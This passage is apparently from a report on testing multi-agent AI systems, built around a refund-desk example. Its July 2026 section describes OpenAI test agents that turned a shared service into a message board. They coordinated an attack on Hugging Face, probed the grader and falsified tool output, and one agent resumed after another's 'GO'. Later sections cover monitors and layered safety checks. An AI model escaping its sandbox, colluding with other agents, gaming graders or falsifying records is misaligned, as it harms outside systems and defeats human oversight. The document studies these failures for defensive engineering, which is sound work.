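The merchandise agent worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering also helped. But the model, tools, prompts and staff changed during the same period, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which made them easier to deal with as customers. Anthropic responded by letting reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system.

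Supervision limited both the damage and what the trial could reveal. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered months later, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. A record of completed deals would not have shown that mistake.

Andon Labs has since used agents to run a shop and a café, each with a lead agent and subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. At the shop, Andon Labs itself employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent can't leave them without wages.

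### The July 2026 incident

A test can also harm live systems when nobody has planned a live trial. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software.

About 1,200 agents then turned the service into an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited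 private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause of the attack. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR explains that some could not be solved in the intended way, although ExploitGym's designers had not made them impossible on purpose. The agents rarely gave up. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found them. Much of the attack was an attempt to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

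The agents also did things together that they would not have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part, although some agents objected or left. The refund desk has the same weakness if the payments agent accepts another agent's message as proof of approval.

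### The warnings that came first

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a series of earlier signs:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
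- On 4 July, the agents' activity put the service out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also cleared the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its importance.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new board.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in three days earlier.

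Restarting the test was probably the most damaging decision. The team had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the people in charge didn't know that supposedly separate agents had been working together. A rule for stopping a test therefore needs a matching rule that nobody restarts it until someone has explained the behaviour that stopped it.

This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's response. METR's evidence of what the agents wrote is strong, because it had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. But the researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material.

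### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to its testing, its training and its response to incidents:

- High-risk code from models must run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with two independent layers of network controls.
- Monitors must read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
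- Clearer rules will set out who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.
- Training will reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

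The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because they were meant to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the products' instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring, as of August, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had studied the incident by then, so the estimate is weaker evidence about what its monitoring would have caught in early July.

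### Isolation as a property to verify

OpenAI's sandboxes were separate machines, but the agents in them could affect each other through a shared service. By the definition used for the refund desk, they had become a multi-agent system, and nobody had specified or tested it as one. The engineers need to write isolation down as a contract. For any two test runs i and j,

no chain of open links leads from anything run i can write to anything run j can read

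They can check this on a map of the sandbox's services, much as the action gate checks where a customer's address could go. The map must include services that seem harmless, because the agents in July could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install software.

The engineers then have to test the real sandbox, since the map may be wrong. They can find accidental leaks by putting a different random string in each run's records and searching every other run's trace for it. To look for deliberate leaks, they can instruct a capable agent in one run to pass a message to an agent in another. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its isolation regularly. Regular testing matters because an unrelated change to a service can open a new link between runs.

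If 300 tests of the refund desk run at once, 44,850 pairs of runs could affect each other. Suppose the runs share one copy of the case record, and an email reader in one run leaves a note there about an ambiguous message. If the email readers in the other runs find the note, all 300 runs might pass because of it. The usual calculation would put the failure rate below about 1%, but it assumes independent runs, and these 300 would provide little more evidence than a single run.

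If an order is missing from the sandbox's database, a refund may be impossible, and a persistent agent may start looking for a way around the problem. Every task should therefore limit the number of steps and give the agent an acceptable alternative, such as referring the case to a human.

The traces also need protection from tampering. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded output of tool calls, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Either way, the risk of falsified records is another reason to read the refund desk's payments from the payment service's ledger, which the agents cannot edit.

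### EU rules on live tests

The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, under Article 2(8) as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the July breach.

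Live tests of high-risk systems have rules of their own. The current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and, since this year's amendment, certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Before a test outside an official regulatory sandbox, the provider must:

- write a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring
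- submit the plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval, which silence for 30 days can replace unless national law rules that out
- register the test, with different arrangements for some sensitive uses, such as law enforcement
- be established in the EU or appoint a legal representative there

The test may last only as long as necessary, up to a maximum of six months, and may be extended once for another six. Data from the test may leave the EU only with suitable safeguards.

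The law firm Cooley says the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The wider testing rules apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Under *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states may also allow live tests for a further group of regulated products if they first adopt a framework for them.

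An ordinary refund desk is probably not a high-risk system, but one that also assessed customers' creditworthiness could be. The time limit would then restrict how much evidence a trial could collect. Six months at 5% of the shop's requests gives about 500 cases, so even with no failures, the trial could only show that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

Consent could also affect the results. Article 61 allows people to be included in a live test only if they freely agree beforehand, after receiving clear information about its nature and aims (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the text as it stood before the amendment). Customers who agree to deal with experimental agents may be more patient than those who refuse, so the shop would have to compare the two groups' past requests before applying the results to everyone.

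## Combining the layers and deciding whether to release

The shop now has proofs, sandbox results and pilot records, but each covers only part of the desk. Before deciding on release, the engineers must combine this evidence into a claim about the whole desk and identify which faults could get past every check.

### Joining two agents' guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines evidence about separate parts of a system. For each part, engineers state an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output when that assumption holds. Two parts fit together if the first part's guarantee satisfies the second part's assumption.

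At the refund desk, the email reader assumes that a message concerns a real order, and guarantees a case record with the right order number, complaint and amount. The policy checker assumes a correct record and guarantees a decision that follows the policy. Suppose the reader breaks its guarantee in 2% of cases, and the checker decides wrongly in 1% of the cases where the record is correct. Then

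P(wrong decision) ≤ 2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98%

This is an upper limit because the checker may reach the right decision from a wrong record. For longer chains, adding the agents' failure rates gives an upper limit. If four agents each fail in 1% of cases, the chain will fail in at most 4%, regardless of how their failures overlap.

The checker's 1% error rate has to be measured on records that the reader wrote. If the engineers measured it on tidy records they wrote themselves, the checker might err four times as often on the reader's correct but rambling records, which would raise the limit to 5.9%.

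Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, list four conditions for joining agent A to agent B:

- A's output has the form that B expects.
- A's guarantee, together with whatever the handoff preserves, satisfies B's assumption.
- A's rules allow nothing that B's rules forbid.
- A still satisfies B's assumption after recovering from an error.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the email reader times out, restarts and adds a second order number to the case record, the checker receives a record that its tests did not include.

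The desk also has a loop, because the checker can send questions back to the reader. If each agent's guarantee assumes that the other has already behaved correctly, the argument is circular. The engineers can avoid this by requiring the reader's first record to depend on the email alone. No general method works for every arrangement of agents, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists assume-guarantee contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge.

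### Three layered designs

Three designs combine separate checks in one architecture. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks a plan at three points in time. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) borrows software engineering's V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) separates the model that proposes actions from a safety check that engineers can update without changing the model.

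| | Three-layer proposal | VReAct | Alignment Flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between layers | The plan and its limits go down; warnings go up | Work goes to a verifier; a rejection goes back to the level at fault | A proposed action goes to the safety check; a score, two measures of uncertainty and a version number go to the gate |
| Guarantee | A minimum probability that all three layers hold | Every run ends in an accepted answer or a refusal that names the failed level | Engineers can trace each decision to a version of the check and return to an earlier one |
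| Main assumption | Engineers can estimate how often each layer succeeds after the earlier ones have | Retry limits are finite and every model call returns | The check receives the relevant facts, and the log is complete |
| Measurements | None | 47 runs on five questions | Two demonstrations |

Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and rules before the robot observes anything. The second finds that one room is closed for a clinical procedure and removes that visit. The third limits speed and force while the robot moves. They argue that no check at a single moment can do all this, because the necessary facts arrive at different times. Similarly, the refund desk has the policy from the start, gets the state of the order from a lookup, and can confirm a payment only after attempting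 it.

The paper's illustrative success rates for the three layers are 95%, 90% and 92%. However the failures overlap, the system succeeds at least 1 − 5% − 10% − 8% = 77% of the time. If the second and third layers succeed in 94% and 96% of the cases that pass the earlier ones, the system succeeds 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7% of the time. A further formula adds back the overlap between pairs of failures and gives 83.0%. This is an upper bound, though the paper calls it a lower bound, because the paper's exact calculation, which also accounts for all three layers failing at once, gives 82.6%. A shop that relied on the 83.0% would therefore overstate its safety. The proposal covers only one agent. For systems with several, Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised human.

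VReAct divides work into three levels: the original request, its split into subtasks, and the individual steps. At the refund desk, putting a toaster's order number in a complaint about a kettle is a fault at the middle level, because each later step may be correct given the input it receives. A verifier at that level would compare the subtasks, find the mismatch, and send the case back to the coordinator. Simple program rules run first, and a model judges only what those rules cannot check.

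Afoud and Wu tested five versions of an agent, built on a small Llama model, on questions that required four linked facts. The two versions without verification answered the question in none of their ten scoreable runs, while a verified version answered correctly in eight of ten and declined to answer in the other two. Repeated runs gave identical results, so the eight successes come from four questions. The verified version also had code that stopped the agent from repeating a tool call, which may explain much of the improvement. Program rules produced eight of the nine corrections, without extra model calls for checking. The pilot did not include the middle verifier, which matters most for a team of agents.

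In the Alignment Flywheel, the safety check outputs its uncertainty about a case and a measure of how little cases of that kind have been audited. If either figure is too high, the gate blocks the action and refers it for review. If the refund desk receives a new kind of false claim, the engineers can add a rule to the check, test it on old cases and release it as a signed update, without retraining the policy checker. If the rule blocks valid claims, they can restore the previous version.

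One demonstration used a learned safety check that wrongly rated 4,927 points on a three-dimensional grid as good. Twelve rounds of updates corrected all of these ratings and preserved the 783 that were already correct. The other used 15 cases of a medical assistant replying to patients. Two updates cut the share referred for review from 60% to 40% and then to zero. Each evaluation used the same 15 cases, so the result shows that the update process works but not how the updated check would handle new messages. Malomgré and Simoens do not claim that either system is safe for real use.

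### When layers share blind spots

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

of the time. Now suppose 5% of faults escape every layer, perhaps because the case record lacks the necessary fact. Each layer then misses about 5.3% of the other faults, which brings its own total to 10%. If those remaining misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

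5% + 95% × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

That is fifty times the first figure, although each layer looks exactly as good as before when tested alone.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, including 560 that a gate should have blocked. Of those 560, a set of pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% and a model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with an expected 1.1%.

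Using a judge from another vendor restored little independence, so the refund desk may gain less from a second developer's model than the earlier results on checking answers suggested. Adding rules did not always help either. A set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but the added rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

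These results do not show that pattern-matching rules are sufficient. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection outside their usual subject, and on another team's data their misses overlapped more with the judges' misses. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks. The shop has to measure how often the rules and the judges miss the same actions in its own cases.

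Bhardwaj and colleagues studied how often agents fail together in 18,000 two-agent tasks, including some on refund policy. In 6,000 of them, both agents ran on the same Mistral model. One agent failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. In 90% of the tasks where either failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this share to 74–79%, but changing the vendor as well had no consistent further effect. Some of the shared failures may come from one agent passing its mistake to the next, although agents that worked separately showed a similar pattern.

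When agents' failures overlap, a chain is more reliable than independence would predict, and a backup is less useful. In the same-model tasks, both agents succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 38.1%, so a chain that needs both agents did better than expected. Both failed 36.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 14.6%, so a backup would have helped much less than expected. The policy checker and payments agent form a chain, while a reviewer of the email reader's work is a backup.

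Correlated failure was a problem before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a newer study of AI-written programs, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether the protections around agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

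Training methods may overlap too. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail:

- an unwillingness to accept the cost of safety
- very large or sudden gains in capability
- models that learn early to fake good behaviour
- collusion between models
- narrow training that causes broadly harmful behaviour
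- tasks that are almost as hard to judge as to do
- dangerous generalisation from training to new situations

Five of these weaknesses affect RLHF, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Debate, in which models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations, share only the last weakness. That weakness affects every technique except Scientist AI, a proposal for models that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Scientist AI and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker models, have fewer weaknesses in theory but would sacrifice more performance or require more effort.

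Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, without measuring failures, and their text contradicts their table on whether deception and collusion affect iterated amplification. Their comparison is still a good reason to count the similar training of the desk's four models as one layer of protection instead of four.

To measure how often the checks at the refund desk all miss the same fault, the engineers can plant 300 varied faults in the sandbox and count how many escape every check. If all the checks miss the same 5% of such faults, about 15 should get through. Staff outside the project should choose some of the faults.

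### The release decision

PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) recommends asking before deployment how a system could fail and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The shop can answer both questions separately for each contract. Two of the requirements in the table need human judgement. The table's figures are illustrative and based on 20,000 requests a year.

| Contract | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
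|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the payments agent pays, and never more than the price | Gate tests on every tool that can move money | The order database has the right price | A wrong price allows an excessive refund | Finance manager |
| A recent approval covers each payment, including a human's above $200 | Gate tests with missing, expired and false approvals | Only the checker and authorised staff can record approvals | A person approves a bad claim | Finance manager |
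| No order receives two refunds | A search of the formal model; 300 forced delays without a second payment | The live service rejects repeated order numbers | Under one request in a million from the delay tested | Finance manager |
| Work keeps moving | A proof against deadlock; tests of the alarm and timer | Staff respond to alarms | Late replies when staff are busy | Customer service manager |
| Addresses stay inside the shop | Gate tests; 3,000 sandbox runs without a leak | The map of links is complete, and the test emails resemble real ones | Up to about 20 leaks a year | Privacy officer |
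| The email reader passes on what matters | 1,000 past emails; 12 omissions, of which a reviewer caught 7 | Future emails resemble past ones | About 100 omissions a year, possibly 210 | Customer service manager |
| The desk decides claims correctly | An audit of 3,000 pilot cases that found 60 wrong decisions | The mix of claims and the policy stay the same | About 400 wrong decisions a year without staff approval | Owner |

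The owner should not accept the last risk as it stands. Suppose the audit found errors in 12 of 2,400 ordinary requests (0.5%) and 48 of 600 disputed claims (8%). If staff keep reviewing disputed claims and catch 90% of the errors, the shop can expect about 112 wrong decisions a year instead of 400, with 80 on ordinary requests and 32 on disputed claims. Reviewing 4,000 disputed claims at three minutes each would take 200 hours a year.

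The privacy officer could ask for more testing, but bringing the limit on leaks down from 20 a year to two would take about 30,000 clean runs. The shop could instead remove street addresses from its confirmation emails. Customers would lose a small convenience, but a message to an old email account would no longer reveal where someone lives.

The engineers should also look for assumptions that appear more than once in the table. For example, a wrong price in the order database could cause both the policy checker and the gate to fail. If the gate also compares each refund with the original payment in the payment service's ledger, an error in the database alone can no longer make both fail.

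With these changes, the shop can reasonably release the desk for ordinary requests, keep staff approval for disputed claims, and leave the pilot's stopping rules in force. If the privacy officer still finds the risk of a leak unacceptable, good results on refunds should not override that judgment.

### The cost of another layer

The shop could add a model reviewer to reduce the 80 errors on ordinary requests. Suppose it catches only 30% of them, because it tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the checker, and wrongly stops 2% of sound decisions. Each year it would prevent 24 errors and delay 318 sound decisions. If each error costs $40, the reviewer saves $960. If staff spend five minutes on every stopped case at $30 an hour, their time costs $855, not counting the expense of running the model. The reviewer is barely worthwhile for small refunds, but the same rates could easily justify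 using one to catch leaked addresses.

Extra components can also make a system less capable. In the VReAct pilot, adding a planner and checks on its plans cut correct answers from eight runs in ten to one in ten, partly because splitting the questions left too few steps for each part. The shop therefore has to measure completed refunds as well as prevented errors.

The delay from a new reviewer may affect the desk's coordination, even though an emailed refund can usually wait another minute. If the reviewer runs while the payments agent holds an order's lock, other cases wait longer. If it runs after approval, a slow review may push the payment past the one-hour limit on the database lookup. The engineers need to add the reviewer to the formal model and repeat the timing tests, even if it only reads and comments on text.

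The team must also decide what happens when a check is unavailable. Blocking payments is sensible, but a two-hour failure of the check then stops every refund for two hours. Status lookups can continue during the failure because they do not move money or send anyone's details.

### Changes that cancel evidence

Evidence about one configuration may not apply to another. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each reliability certificate to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced it. The refund desk can keep some of its evidence after a change only if the assumptions behind that evidence still hold.

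| Change | Evidence it cancels | Evidence that can remain | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model for the policy checker | The checker's error rates, whole-desk results and overlap with reviewers | Gate rules and any order of steps that ordinary code enforces | Checker, handoff and whole-desk tests, including hidden kinds of request; then a short shadow run |
| An edited prompt | The agent's error rates and whole-desk results; corrections for simulated customers if conversations change | Tests of unchanged agents and proofs that do not rely on the prompt | That agent's tests, its handoffs and a sample of whole-desk tasks |
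| New payment service rules | The proof against second refunds and the timing results | Tests of how agents read emails | The model search, forced delays and payment gate tests |
| A new refund policy | Affected contracts, expected answers and decision error rates | The coordination proof, if the steps stay the same | Translation checks, policy tests and whole-desk tests |
| Customers' own agents begin writing | Success rates and corrections based on human customers | Payment limits and the internal coordination proof | Attacks and conversations with several outside agents; then a small live share |
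| Another agent joins the desk | The coordination proof, link map and whole-desk results | Tests of unchanged agents on unchanged inputs | The model search, link checks, whole-desk tests and a new pilot |
| An update to the gate | The changed rule's miss and false-alarm rates | Tests of agents before they reach the gate | Recorded runs, attacks and recovery after a block |

To use this table, the engineers need a link from every assumption to the evidence that depends on it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes such links for formal proofs. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can trace the policy to each contract whose proof relies on it. The shop can do the same for tests, using the configuration it recorded for each run.

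PwC also recommends giving each agent and the assembled system separate identifiers and versions, and doing a new assessment when an agent joins another system. If the shop reuses its email reader for warranty claims, for example, the old tests provide little evidence about whether it extracts a serial number correctly.

A system can change without anyone requesting it. In one of Yang's collections of judgements, the supplier used a different model from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. The refund desk should therefore compare that name with the approved version on every call, and pass the case to staff if they differ.
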